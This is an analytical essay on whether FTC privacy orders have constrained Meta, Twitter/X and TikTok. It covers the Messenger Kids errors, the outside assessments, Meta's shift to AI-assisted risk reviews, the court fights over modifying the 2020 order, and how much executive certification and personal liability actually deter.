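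Facebook's response is better evidence of a change. Its executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated user data, but the company did not confirm this publicly until March 2018. In 2020 Facebook contacted the regulator within 13 days. The new order's reporting rules may explain this, but so may the company's recent scandal and $5 billion penalty.

### Errors in Messenger Kids

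Facebook launched Messenger Kids, a messaging and video app for children under 13, in December 2017. The company told parents that children could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. The FTC alleged that coding errors let children communicate with unapproved contacts in two ways.

The first error affected group chats on Android phones. If a child started a chat with two friends at once, the app checked that the child's parents had approved both friends, but not that the two friends' parents had approved each other's child. Between June 2018 and July 2019, 5,658 children exchanged messages with unapproved contacts. That is about one in 300 of the users the app had in October 2019. Facebook learned of the problem when an employee noticed that his child was talking to someone he had not approved.

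The second error let children join group video calls with unapproved contacts. Facebook's ordinary Messenger app let users add people to a call, and extra code was supposed to block this when a child was on the call. In November 2018 an engineer accidentally deleted part of that code from the iPhone version. Another engineer restored it in January 2019 without realising that the deletion had disabled a safeguard for children. In May 2019 a similar mistake affected the Android version, and Facebook fixed it in July. In all, 3,625 children took part in such calls, and some of these children are also counted in the group chat figure.

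Facebook told the FTC about both problems on 15 July 2019. All of this happened before the 2020 order, so the errors are evidence about Facebook's practice under the old programme, not evidence that the new one failed. The FTC counted the contacts but did not allege that anyone injured a child through them. Children were still at risk, especially on video calls, where an approved adult could add someone the child's parents had never heard of.

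### Meta's answer

Meta filed its reply to the findings in April 2024. The public version omits nearly all of the argument but includes the headings and part of an expert's report. In the headings, Meta (2024) said that it had "discovered, disclosed, and remediated" the errors, that it had already dealt with all of Protiviti's 2021 findings, and that its programme exceeded the order's requirements.

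The expert argued that software as complex as Facebook's will always contain some errors. Seven conditions had to coincide before an expired app could receive data, and the expert thought more or better routine testing would not have revealed the error. The expert also praised the speed of the repairs. Facebook later added a check on every message in Messenger Kids, which had previously checked only when a chat began.

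This is a reasonable defence of the individual engineers, but a less convincing one of the company, which chose to build the expired-apps feature in weeks and then described its protection in absolute terms. The second video-call error is also harder to excuse than the first, because Facebook already knew in January 2019 that its blocking code could disappear by accident. Nobody recognised what this meant for children, so the same kind of mistake could happen again in May. An internal programme cannot prevent every error, but it can make sure that staff investigate the consequences of the ones they find.

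Meta's other main argument concerned timing. Protti told Swift that Protiviti had made an "initial six-month assessment of a 20-year Order". The order required the assessor to identify gaps and weaknesses, so finding some did not automatically mean that Meta had broken it. The report was almost two years old by the time the FTC acted. But the assessment began only after the six months that the order allowed for preparation. Whether the gaps amounted to violations depends on how serious they were, and the redactions conceal that.

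The next assessment came in 2023. In a heading in its reply, Meta said that the assessment "affirms the original design" of the programme and its continued growth, but the public version omits the text under that heading. This is Meta's lawyers' reading of the assessor's report, so it is much weaker evidence than the report itself. The order required an assessment every two years, so another was due in 2025.

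### Spending, staff and product launches

Facebook's most visible response to the order was to spend money. Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) put the total since 2019 at $5.5 billion and said that its privacy teams had grown to more than 3,000 people. A year later, Meta (2025) put the total at more than $8 billion. Spending averaged a little over $1 billion a year until January 2024, then rose to about $2.5 billion over the next year. The published headcount stayed at just over 3,000, so the extra money probably went mostly on technology.

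These are Meta's own figures, and they depend on what it counts as privacy work. Meta also had reasons to spend besides the order, including the GDPR and a growing number of other laws. But Meta dates the change to the settlement. Its *Privacy Progress Update* describes the summer of 2019 as the moment the company realised that it needed "an order of magnitude greater investment in privacy". Even if only two-thirds of the $8 billion resulted from the order, complying with the conduct terms cost Meta more than the $5 billion penalty.

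Spending can pay for symbolic compliance as easily as for real protection, so a better test of constraint is whether the order stopped or changed any products. Protti wrote in 2021 that teams in every business unit had to "adjust their plans", but gave no examples. The review system could delay a launch, because staff could not release an update until the reviewers had approved it. Meta assessed about 1,400 products a month, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Reports $8 Billion Investment in Privacy Infrastructure Since 2019* (2025), a brief summary of the company's announcement. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the reviewers made without knowing how many of those products they altered or rejected.

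Meta also made a clear change in practice in 2021, when it deleted its facial recognition templates. However, Swift described the deletion as separate from compliance with the order, which required only consent for certain users. The order may have made the technology less attractive, but other legal risks and public criticism also gave Meta reasons to drop it.

Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, told Swift that Facebook had made the user's experience "more manageable" but had not changed its basic business of collecting data about what people say and where they go online. The order had not required Facebook to change that business, so Butler's criticism shows the limits of the order more than any failure to obey it.

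### Automating the reviews

In 2025 Meta began to replace much of the human review it had built up since the settlement. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents they had obtained, the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments covered harm to children and the spread of falsehoods as well as privacy.

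Under the old process, human reviewers had to approve a change before release. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and sets requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but in most cases the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

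Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents suggested that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He thought some automation could help but that too much would inevitably make the reviews worse. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook, thought Meta needed more AI to combine speed with quality, as long as people checked it.

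Protiviti had recommended more automation in 2021, so automation alone is not evidence of evasion. It had also written that nearly all effective privacy programmes make product teams responsible for everyday controls. Automated checks that are applied the same way every time may catch routine problems that a tired reviewer misses. But Protiviti's first observation was that the privacy department needed a stronger independent role, and letting product teams decide when to involve a human reviewer seems to weaken that role.

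A system that relies on a team's answers to a questionnaire will probably miss risks that the team has not noticed. The expired-apps and Messenger Kids errors were both of that kind. Human reviewers missed them too, so the old process does not prove that people would do better. To find out, someone would need to compare the two methods on the same products and count the serious risks each one missed.

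Meta introduced the new process in April and May 2025, just as that year's assessment period was ending. If the assessor keeps to the two-year cycle, its first report on a full period of automated reviews will come in 2027.

*Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that on 23 October 2025 Meta told employees in its risk division it was eliminating jobs because technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. If 100 of those people had all belonged to the privacy workforce of 3,000, it would have shrunk by about 3%, which is a small cut. Like the earlier growth in staff, this is a change in inputs, and fewer reviewers do not necessarily mean worse protection.

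The changes show how much discretion the order leaves Meta. Meta cannot lawfully abandon pre-launch reviews, which it could do if the programme were purely voluntary. But it could reassign most of the work from privacy specialists to software and product teams without first asking a court to change the order. An internal announcement quoted by Allyn and Bond said decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This suggests the law there affected how far Meta went, although the announcement did not promise that people would do the European reviews.

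### The WhatsApp security lawsuit

The most serious recent claims about Meta's conduct under the order come from Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp and who sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day, and that Meta was breaking the FTC order. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reported that Meta had dismissed Baig in February, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Meta denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

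Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders and certain related offences. It does not automatically protect those who report weak security or a breach of a privacy order. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but allowed him to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), Beeler found that Baig had not given enough facts to show that he had reported violations the Act covers.

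Baig has since revised the complaint, and by late October 2026 Meta was asking the court to dismiss the fourth version permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that Baig was repeating theories the court had already rejected and had still not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected complaints.

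If Baig's claims are accurate, the engineers' access to data was a failure of practice, and the people who lost their accounts were directly harmed. A figure for privacy spending would show neither. The dispute so far has been about whether the Act protects his complaints, so the March ruling neither supports nor refutes his claims that WhatsApp was insecure. The case could end before those claims are tested in court.

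### What one company can show

The evidence shows more clearly whether Meta carried out particular duties than whether the order worked. Meta created the board committee, hired the staff, set up the reviews and submitted to a more demanding assessment. These are real changes, but nobody has published a measure of how much they reduced the misuse of data or how much harm they prevented. Counting Meta's failures since 2020 cannot settle whether the order worked either, because no similar company without an order faced an equally persistent assessor.

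Comparing assessments of the same company is more informative. PwC passed Facebook's privacy programme in 2017, when the company's executives knew about Cambridge Analytica. Protiviti found substantial gaps in 2021, after Facebook had spent heavily on a larger programme. Facebook's controls had probably not got worse, so the likelier explanation is that Protiviti looked harder. Facebook chose and paid both firms, with the FTC's required approval, but only the 2020 order stopped the assessor from relying mainly on what managers told it. Protiviti also knew about the scandal and the criticism of PwC, which would have made any firm more careful, whatever the order required.

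## Can a regulator enforce an order when the company resists?

A more demanding assessor constrains Meta only if somebody can act on the findings. The FTC tried to act on them on 3 May 2023, when it proposed rewriting the 2020 order. Three and a half years later, none of the proposed changes had taken effect, and no court had decided whether they were justified.

The 2020 order stayed in force throughout, so Meta still had to review its products, report incidents and pay for assessments. Meta was resisting an attempt to add to those duties, which is easier than resisting duties that already apply.

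### What the FTC proposed

The FTC Act lets the agency change its own orders if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The agency must first serve an order to show cause, and the company has 30 days to answer. The commissioners then decide, after a hearing if important facts are in dispute. An appeals court can review their decision.

The FTC voted 3–0 to start this process. The most far-reaching proposal was a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta could have used that data only to provide its services or keep them secure, and could not have profited from it even after those users became adults. The ban would have covered Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's virtual reality products.

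Another proposal would have stopped Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. Protiviti, the assessor, had found gaps in 2021, so the ban could have stopped launches from the first day. It might cost Meta more than most fines, and the losses would start immediately. But the assessor, which Meta pays, would have decided when the ban ended.

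Meta would also have had to get users' consent for any future facial recognition and apply the order to companies it bought. It would have had to report when it broke its own privacy commitments, whereas the 2020 incident rule covers only misuse by outsiders.

Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to begin the process but doubted that the FTC had the legal authority to ban the company from profiting from minors' data. In a separate statement, he wrote that the agency had to show a connection between the original order, the later violations and the new terms, and he questioned whether one existed here.

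Bedoya's point was reasonable. Only one of the FTC's allegations, the one about Messenger Kids, specifically concerned children, and it was about who could contact them, not advertising. The freeze on launches followed much more directly from Protiviti's findings.

The FTC tried to change its order against Meta instead of asking for a new penalty. This kept the decision with the commissioners, at least until Meta challenged their power to make it. The FTC could have asked the Department of Justice to sue over the alleged violations, as it had in 2019, but a judge would then have controlled the case from the start.

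### Whose order is it?

The 2019 settlement consisted of a short court order, called the Stipulated Order, and Attachment A, which set out the detailed privacy duties in the form of an FTC order.

In Part II of its order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required Facebook to "consent" to the FTC reopening the 2012 case and replacing the old order with Attachment A. In Part IV, the court kept jurisdiction over the "construction, modification, and enforcement of this Stipulated Order".

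The dispute is about what "this Stipulated Order" includes. If it means only the court's five pages, the FTC can change the privacy duties using its ordinary powers. If it includes Attachment A, the duties are part of the court's judgment, and Meta argues that only the judge can change them.

Before answering the FTC, Meta asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, to block the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite a court's judgment and that the proposals were too far removed from the 2020 order, an objection similar to Bedoya's concern. It also argued that the FTC's structure and the proceeding were unconstitutional.

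On 27 November 2023 Kelly ruled that he had no jurisdiction over most of the dispute. He had ordered Facebook to consent to the new privacy duties but had not ordered the company to obey them. The FTC imposed them a few days after his order, by a vote of three to two. Kelly thought the commissioners would hardly have needed to vote if the court had already made the duties binding.

One sentence in Attachment A, "This Court has jurisdiction over this matter", seemed to help Meta. Kelly found neither side's explanation of it persuasive, and the government conceded that it might be a drafting error. Kelly pointed out that the parties could have avoided the problem by putting the duties in the court's order, as the government and Amazon did in another case in July 2023. Meta called his distinction "the height of empty formalism".

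The appeals court reversed Kelly on 16 May 2025. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for three judges that the two documents supported both readings. The court order's title included the words "injunctive relief", and nearly all of that relief was in Attachment A, but Attachment A bore the FTC's name, case number and signature.

Kelly's own opinion from April 2020 settled the matter against his 2023 reading. He had written that the Stipulated Order "spells out Facebook's obligations precisely", although almost all of those obligations were in Attachment A. His warning to Facebook about further violations would also have made little sense if he had no power over the new privacy order.

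The judges held only that Kelly had jurisdiction over Attachment A, and they returned the case to him to consider Meta's arguments. The ruling was a smaller victory for Meta than some accounts suggest. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, read it as barring the agency from changing the order.

He therefore has to decide whether the FTC keeps its usual power to change a document that is both an agency order and part of a court's judgment. The statute supports the FTC because it allows changes "at any time", and Attachment A does not say that the agency gave up this power. It even lets Facebook ask the FTC to modify certain terms. Meta can answer that a company which pays $5 billion to end a lawsuit expects the judgment to be final, and that an agency should not be able to rewrite what a court has ordered. If Meta wins, the FTC could still ask Kelly to change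 the judgment, but it would have to persuade him under the court's own rules.

### How long the changes have waited

Two days after losing in November 2023, Meta filed a second lawsuit, limited to its constitutional arguments. Judge Randolph Moss refused to pause the FTC's proceeding and called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak" (Insurance Journal, 2024). An appeals court also refused on 29 March 2024, writing of Meta's five constitutional challenges that "None has a likelihood of success" (Fortune, 2024).

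That was a Friday, and Meta filed its answer with the FTC the following Monday. By then, repeated extensions had stretched the 30-day deadline to 11 months. So Meta took part in the process once the courts left it no alternative.

In November 2024, the FTC's commissioners heard arguments about their authority to modify consent orders. They concluded in *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that they had this authority, subject to the appeal then pending. An agency's view of its own powers is not strong evidence, and the FTC lost the appeal a few months later.

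| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | FTC proposes changes to the 2020 order |
| 27 November 2023 | Kelly rules that he has no jurisdiction |
| 29 November 2023 | Meta files its constitutional lawsuit |
| 14 March 2024 | Moss refuses to pause the FTC |
| 29 March 2024 | Appeals court also refuses |
| 1 April 2024 | Meta answers the FTC's allegations |
| 16 May 2025 | Appeals court reverses Kelly's 2023 ruling |
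| Early 2026 | Meta renews its request to block the FTC |
| 12 November 2026 | Kelly hears the renewed request |

In its renewed motion, Meta said that letting the FTC continue would deprive it of "the forum for which it bargained" (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government replied that Meta had settled knowing the law "allows the Commission to modify its own administrative order" (quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). At the hearing on 12 November, Meta's lawyer again argued that only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). By 5 December 2026 there was no news of a ruling.

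The FTC proposed changing its 2020 order against Meta when the order was only three years old. Three years and seven months later, the changes were still pending. Everyone who was 15 or older when the FTC made the proposals is now an adult, so a ban on Meta profiting from minors' data would come too late to protect that group.

Instagram was estimated to earn $4.8 billion a year from American minors. Assuming the ban would have cut that by only a tenth, each year of delay was worth about $480 million in revenue to Meta.

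Obstruction explains at most part of the delay. Meta won its appeal, so it had a serious legal argument, and the FTC helped to draft the documents that caused the confusion. The courts were also slow. The appeal alone lasted almost 18 months, and Kelly heard the renewed motion another 18 months after the reversal.

The wait may not end soon. Whoever loses before Kelly can appeal. If the FTC wins, it must still resolve the disputed facts and decide which changes to make, and Meta could then ask an appeals court to review them.

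State attorneys general moved faster with a new lawsuit than the FTC did with an existing order. They sued five months after the FTC's proposal and had settled with Meta by August 2026, with a trial under way, while the FTC was still arguing about which institution should hear its case. The settlement's conduct terms do little about Meta's profits from teenagers' data, but Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*, reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considered the reforms much more important than the money.

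### Staff who cited an order at Twitter

Twitter, now X, offers a better example of an order affecting what a company did on a particular day. The company had been under an FTC order since 2011, after hackers took control of users' accounts. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had broken that order. The government alleged that Twitter had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security to target advertisements, affecting more than 140 million users. Facebook had faced a very similar allegation in 2019. Twitter's penalty was about 3% of its revenue in the previous year, and a new order required a broader privacy and security programme with outside assessments.

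Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and soon dismissed about half the staff. Several senior privacy and security officers resigned. In December Musk invited a group of writers to examine the company's internal records, which they published as the "Twitter Files".

In a February 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote that Musk had told employees to give one of the outsiders full access to everything at Twitter, and that the company had issued that person a laptop and an internal account. By her account, long-serving security employees feared that this would expose users' private information and might violate the FTC's order. They intervened, and the outsiders had to rely on employees to look up material for them.

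If this account is right, the order gave employees a reason to limit an instruction from Musk, the company's owner, while he was dismissing many of their colleagues. An internal policy would probably have been a weaker reason, since Musk could have changed it immediately. But the order's effect also depended on employees who knew what it required and were willing to object, and a few more resignations might have left none.

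Khan was defending the FTC's investigation against critics in Congress, so this is an interested party's summary of what witnesses told the agency. The employees might have objected even without an order, because giving an outsider unrestricted access is poor security practice.

The critics thought the FTC had overreached. In a March 2023 report, the committee's Republican majority said the agency had made more than 350 demands of Twitter in about three months. These included requests for the names of journalists who had received access and for internal communications about Musk. X later accused the FTC of pressing its assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach a negative conclusion, and asked a federal court in California to end or change the order.

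Some of these complaints are stronger than others. An agency enforcing a privacy order has good reason to ask which outsiders saw users' data, even if those outsiders are journalists. It is less clear why the agency needed every communication about the company's owner. Assessors are also less independent if they expect the regulator to want a particular answer, just as they are if they rely on the company's managers.

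The court refused X's request on 16 November 2023. It held that the FTC's order did not become a court order just because the court had ordered Twitter to consent to it. Kelly cited the decision 11 days later, because the clause in Twitter's case was identical to the one in Facebook's. The later reversal in Facebook's case relied on Kelly's 2020 opinion and does not bind courts in California. The FTC's order against Twitter runs for 20 years, until 2042, but under the California ruling the agency could relax it without a judge's approval.

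### TikTok's $100 million clause

A regulator may itself want to stop enforcing an order. TikTok has been bound by a court order since February 2019 as the successor to Musical.ly, an app that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had bought. The FTC alleged that Musical.ly knew young children used its app but collected their names, email addresses and other details without parental consent. The company paid $5.7 million, and the order required it to follow the children's privacy law, remove videos made by users under 13, and either delete improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it. Its duties to keep records and report to the government last until 2029.

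The Department of Justice sued TikTok and ByteDance in August 2024. It alleged that TikTok had let millions of children under 13 open accounts without their parents' knowledge and had made it hard for parents to get the accounts deleted, according to Claims Journal (2026). When the FTC announced the suit, it said the companies had also broken the 2019 order.

The two sides settled in August 2026 for up to $400 million, and TikTok admitted no wrongdoing, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. TikTok would pay $300 million at once and the other $100 million only if the court ended the 2019 order. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, suggested that either the government negotiated an extra $100 million for ending the supervision or TikTok thought escaping it was worth that much. Both explanations can be true. The clause put a price on an order's conduct terms,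 which companies and regulators rarely do. That price was about 17 times the original penalty, for roughly three remaining years of supervision.

It also gave the government a financial reason to stop supervising a company that it had just accused of breaking the law. The settlement contained no new conduct terms, according to MLex (2026), so without the 2019 order TikTok would have had no special duties. The government responded that TikTok would still have to obey the children's privacy law, according to the law firm Duane Morris. This answer is stronger here than in most FTC cases, because this law carries civil penalties even for a first violation. But TikTok would no longer have to send reports or answer to a judge who already knew its history.

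*US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the government had pointed to changes in TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices. ByteDance had agreed in January to a majority American-owned joint venture, which said it had built systems to find children who lied about their age. Judge George Wu wrote in a tentative ruling that without further details he could not tell whether these changes were "a durable remedy".

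On 21 September Judge Wu refused to end the order, saying the Justice Department had given him no information about why he should (Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) said he had rejected the whole settlement, while Law360 described only his refusal to end the order.

When a court controls an order, the government needs a judge's agreement to relax it, and in the TikTok case Judge Wu did not agree. If Meta is right about its own order, the government also needs a judge's agreement to tighten it. The FTC can more easily strengthen an order it controls itself when a company misbehaves, but it can also more easily abandon that order when the agency's leaders change.

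### Budgets, presidents and commissioners

The FTC is small compared with the companies it regulates. Congress gave it about $426 million for all its work in 2024, less than Meta took in on an average day in 2025. The agency told Congress in 2019 that about 40 of its staff worked on internet privacy and data security, while Meta says its privacy teams have more than 3,000 people. Civil penalties go to the Treasury, so the FTC could not use Facebook's $5 billion penalty to hire investigators.

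More money would help the FTC find violations and perhaps check more of what assessors tell it. It would have helped less in the Meta case, where the Department of Justice argues for the government in Kelly's court. Most of the time since 2023 has been spent on litigation, and a larger FTC staff could not make an appeals court rule sooner.

A company can also wait for a new government. MLex reported that TikTok offered $1 billion in 2024, along with changes in how it treated young users, and that the Biden administration rejected the offer and asked for more. MLex could not confirm what the changes were. Two years later the Trump administration accepted at most $400 million and no changes. If the report is accurate, waiting saved TikTok at least $600 million. Politics may not explain the whole difference, because TikTok's American business had new owners by 2026.

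The Meta case has not followed that pattern so far. The FTC proposed its changes under President Biden, and in April 2026 the government was still defending the agency's right to make them. But any administration would want to keep that power, and the present commissioners could win in court and then drop the proposal, including its ban on profiting from minors' data.

For most of the FTC's history, the president could not simply order such a choice. The FTC Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without alleging any of these. Slaughter, who had dissented from the 2019 Facebook settlement, sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed her dismissal to take effect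 while it considered the case.

A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can, in practice, decide which companies the FTC pursues. Supporters of this power argue that voters should be able to hold an elected official responsible for what the agency does. But the power could weaken deterrence by making a company's risk of punishment depend on its relations with the White House. Penalties would not necessarily become rarer, since a president could also use the agency against companies he dislikes. However, if punishment depends on political favour instead of conduct, even a very large penalty gives a company more reason to seek that favour than to protect its users' data.

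The orders also last much longer than any administration. Meta's 2020 order cannot expire until 2040, a period that includes five presidential elections. A company planning a product under such an order has to guess how several future governments will enforce it, and it may reasonably expect at least one of them to be lenient.

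## Does personal liability change what executives do?

Governments and executives both change during a 20-year order. The people who approve a product may leave long before the company pays a fine or settlement for it. Sheryl Sandberg was Facebook's chief operating officer throughout the Cambridge Analytica affair, but she had left by 2026, when Meta agreed to pay the states $459 million over it.

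Executives who stay bear little of a fine, because shareholders pay it. Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion when it settled with the states in August 2026. An executive with $17 million of its shares owned about 0.001% of the company, and so bore about $122,000 of the $12.2 billion in guaranteed payments. A bonus for meeting a growth target can easily be larger than that.

The deterrence condition therefore looks different for a person. Suppose that an illegal practice earns an executive a personal reward b, such as a bonus, and that the executive owns a share s of the company. Let L be the cost of a personal punishment and π the chance of it. With G, p and F as before, and leaving out delay, an executive who cares only about money complies when

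b + sG < spF + πL

If s is tiny, the company's gain and its fine both almost vanish, and only πL can offset the bonus.

A company facing a large fine has its own reason to discipline staff. But the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993) that a company can do little worse to employees than dismiss them. That may not be enough to deter serious offences, for which the state can send people to prison.

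Zuckerberg is an unusual case. He owned about 13% of Facebook in 2019, so the $5 billion penalty cost him roughly $650 million on paper, more than a regulator would normally fine an individual. But he controlled most of the votes, so nobody inside the company could discipline him.

Companies also insure their directors and officers, and often promise to cover their legal costs. Black, Cheffins and Klausner searched 25 years of American cases for *Outside Director Liability* (2006) and found only 13 in which outside directors had paid anything themselves. Some forms of personal liability are much easier than others to pass on to someone else.

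| Form | Consequence for the person | Can the company or an insurer bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Punishment for signing a statement known to be false | Depends on the punishment |
| Civil liability | Fines, damages or personal duties | Often the money, but not the duties |
| Criminal liability | A conviction, and perhaps a fine or prison | Usually only the legal costs |
| Ban from office | Loss of a post or a career | No |
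| Claim by shareholders | Damages owed to the company | Insurers often pay |

### What Zuckerberg signs

Under the 2020 order, Zuckerberg certifies Facebook's compliance every quarter and year. According to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*, the agency's chairman compared this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that requires American chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

The Facebook order approved by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia is less strongly worded than the FTC's warning of personal penalties for a false certification. Under the order, Zuckerberg signs the certifications on the company's behalf, acting "solely in his official capacity". He states that the privacy programme complies in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material failure it knows of. The order requires Facebook to swear to some of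 its other reports under penalty of perjury, but it does not require an oath for the certifications.

Signing in an official capacity would not protect an executive who deliberately lied. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a material false statement to a government agency faces up to five years in prison, whether or not the statement is sworn. It would be harder to prove what Zuckerberg knew, because he is allowed to rely on statements from subordinates and could answer that his staff had assured him all was well.

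Chopra, who dissented from the settlement, thought the comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley was misleading. Accounts must follow detailed standards, so an expert can often show that a figure is wrong. No comparable standard defines an adequate privacy programme. Civil penalties may be a more realistic threat, and Chopra cited two cases from the 1990s in which officers accepted penalties for violating FTC orders.

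No challenge to any of Zuckerberg's certifications appears to have become public. The FTC directed its May 2023 allegations at the company alone, and the unredacted parts do not mention a false certification. The dates help to explain this, because the duty to certify began only after the order's first anniversary, so the first certification was not due until November 2021. The coding errors were over by then, and the assessment the FTC relied on had ended in April 2021. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta also denied that the errors were evidence of any violation.

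If Zuckerberg met every deadline, he had signed 21 quarterly certifications by mid-November 2026. Commissioner Christine Wilson, who voted for the settlement, said that the sign-offs were "focusing" the minds of managers and employees, but she gave no measurements (BloombergQuint's *Facebook Probe Should Look to Privacy, FTC Democrat Urges States*). Her view is plausible, mainly because subordinates must sign statements first. A manager who runs part of the programme is more likely than Zuckerberg to know when it is failing, and would find it harder to plead ignorance.

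### Did Facebook pay more to protect him?

Facebook shareholders argued that the threat of personal liability had already influenced the company in 2019. They brought a derivative suit in Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated. In such a suit, investors sue directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. They accused the board of failing to stop repeated privacy violations, and of agreeing to the $5 billion settlement partly to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability.

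Some circumstances fit this theory. Facebook had told the court that the FTC could not have won anything close to $5 billion at trial, so it may have been paying for something else as well. The settlement released its officers and directors from claims under the 2012 order. Next TV reported that the FTC had not deposed Zuckerberg, and that the agency believed it got more from the settlement than it would have by trying to depose him and leaving him exposed. His exposure therefore seems to have been part of the bargain. But Facebook also got a release for itself, avoided a trial and admitted nothing, which any board might have paid a lot for.

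The trial of Meta investors' suit against Zuckerberg and other officials began on 16 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first ever trial of a claim that directors failed in their duty to oversee a company. A former director testified that "there wasn't any indication" that Zuckerberg was personally involved in the Cambridge Analytica failures (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*). The parties announced a settlement at the start of the second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

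*Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) valued the claim at $7 billion or more, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported $8 billion. The defendants settled for $190 million, less than 3% of either figure, and insurers paid. Insurance Journal reported that Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, protect employees who report privacy failures from retaliation, and adopt a code of conduct for directors. The court approved the deal in April 2026.

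The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the $190 million settlement, with the rest going to Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*. If they received the full 30%, Meta got $133 million. Zuckerberg, a defendant in the case, owned about 13% of the company, so he would have gained about $17 million indirectly.

Unlike the FTC, the shareholders' lawyers deposed 27 witnesses, including Zuckerberg and Sandberg, and obtained more than 1.7 million documents. But no judge ruled on whether Facebook had overpaid. If the shareholders were right, personal liability strongly influenced the people running Facebook, but it led them to spend the company's money on protecting Zuckerberg instead of better protecting users' data.

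### Lessons from company accounts

Accounting has a longer record of certification. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive or finance chief who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined American companies' results from 1987 to 2005 for signs of manipulation. Companies can inflate their profits through accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. This kind of manipulation rose until the law passed in 2002 and then fell.

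Companies can also improve their profits by changing how they operate, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This became less common before the law passed and more common afterwards. These methods can cost a company more in the long run, but they are harder to challenge and don't necessarily make a certification false. Executives seem to have responded to the new law partly by switching to methods it did not cover. Similarly, a privacy officer might complete every required review while the company collects as much data as before.

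Certification alone cannot explain these changes. The law also created a new regulator for auditors and required tougher checks on internal controls, and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had already frightened companies.

A separate order allows a narrower test. In June 2002, just before the law passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission told the heads of about 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007, *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*) found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose at banks, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to understand. Both studies measured investors' reactions to the signatures, which are only indirect evidence of what the executives did.

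Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' suit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. Zuckerberg's reliance on his subordinates' statements could support a similar defence in a criminal case.

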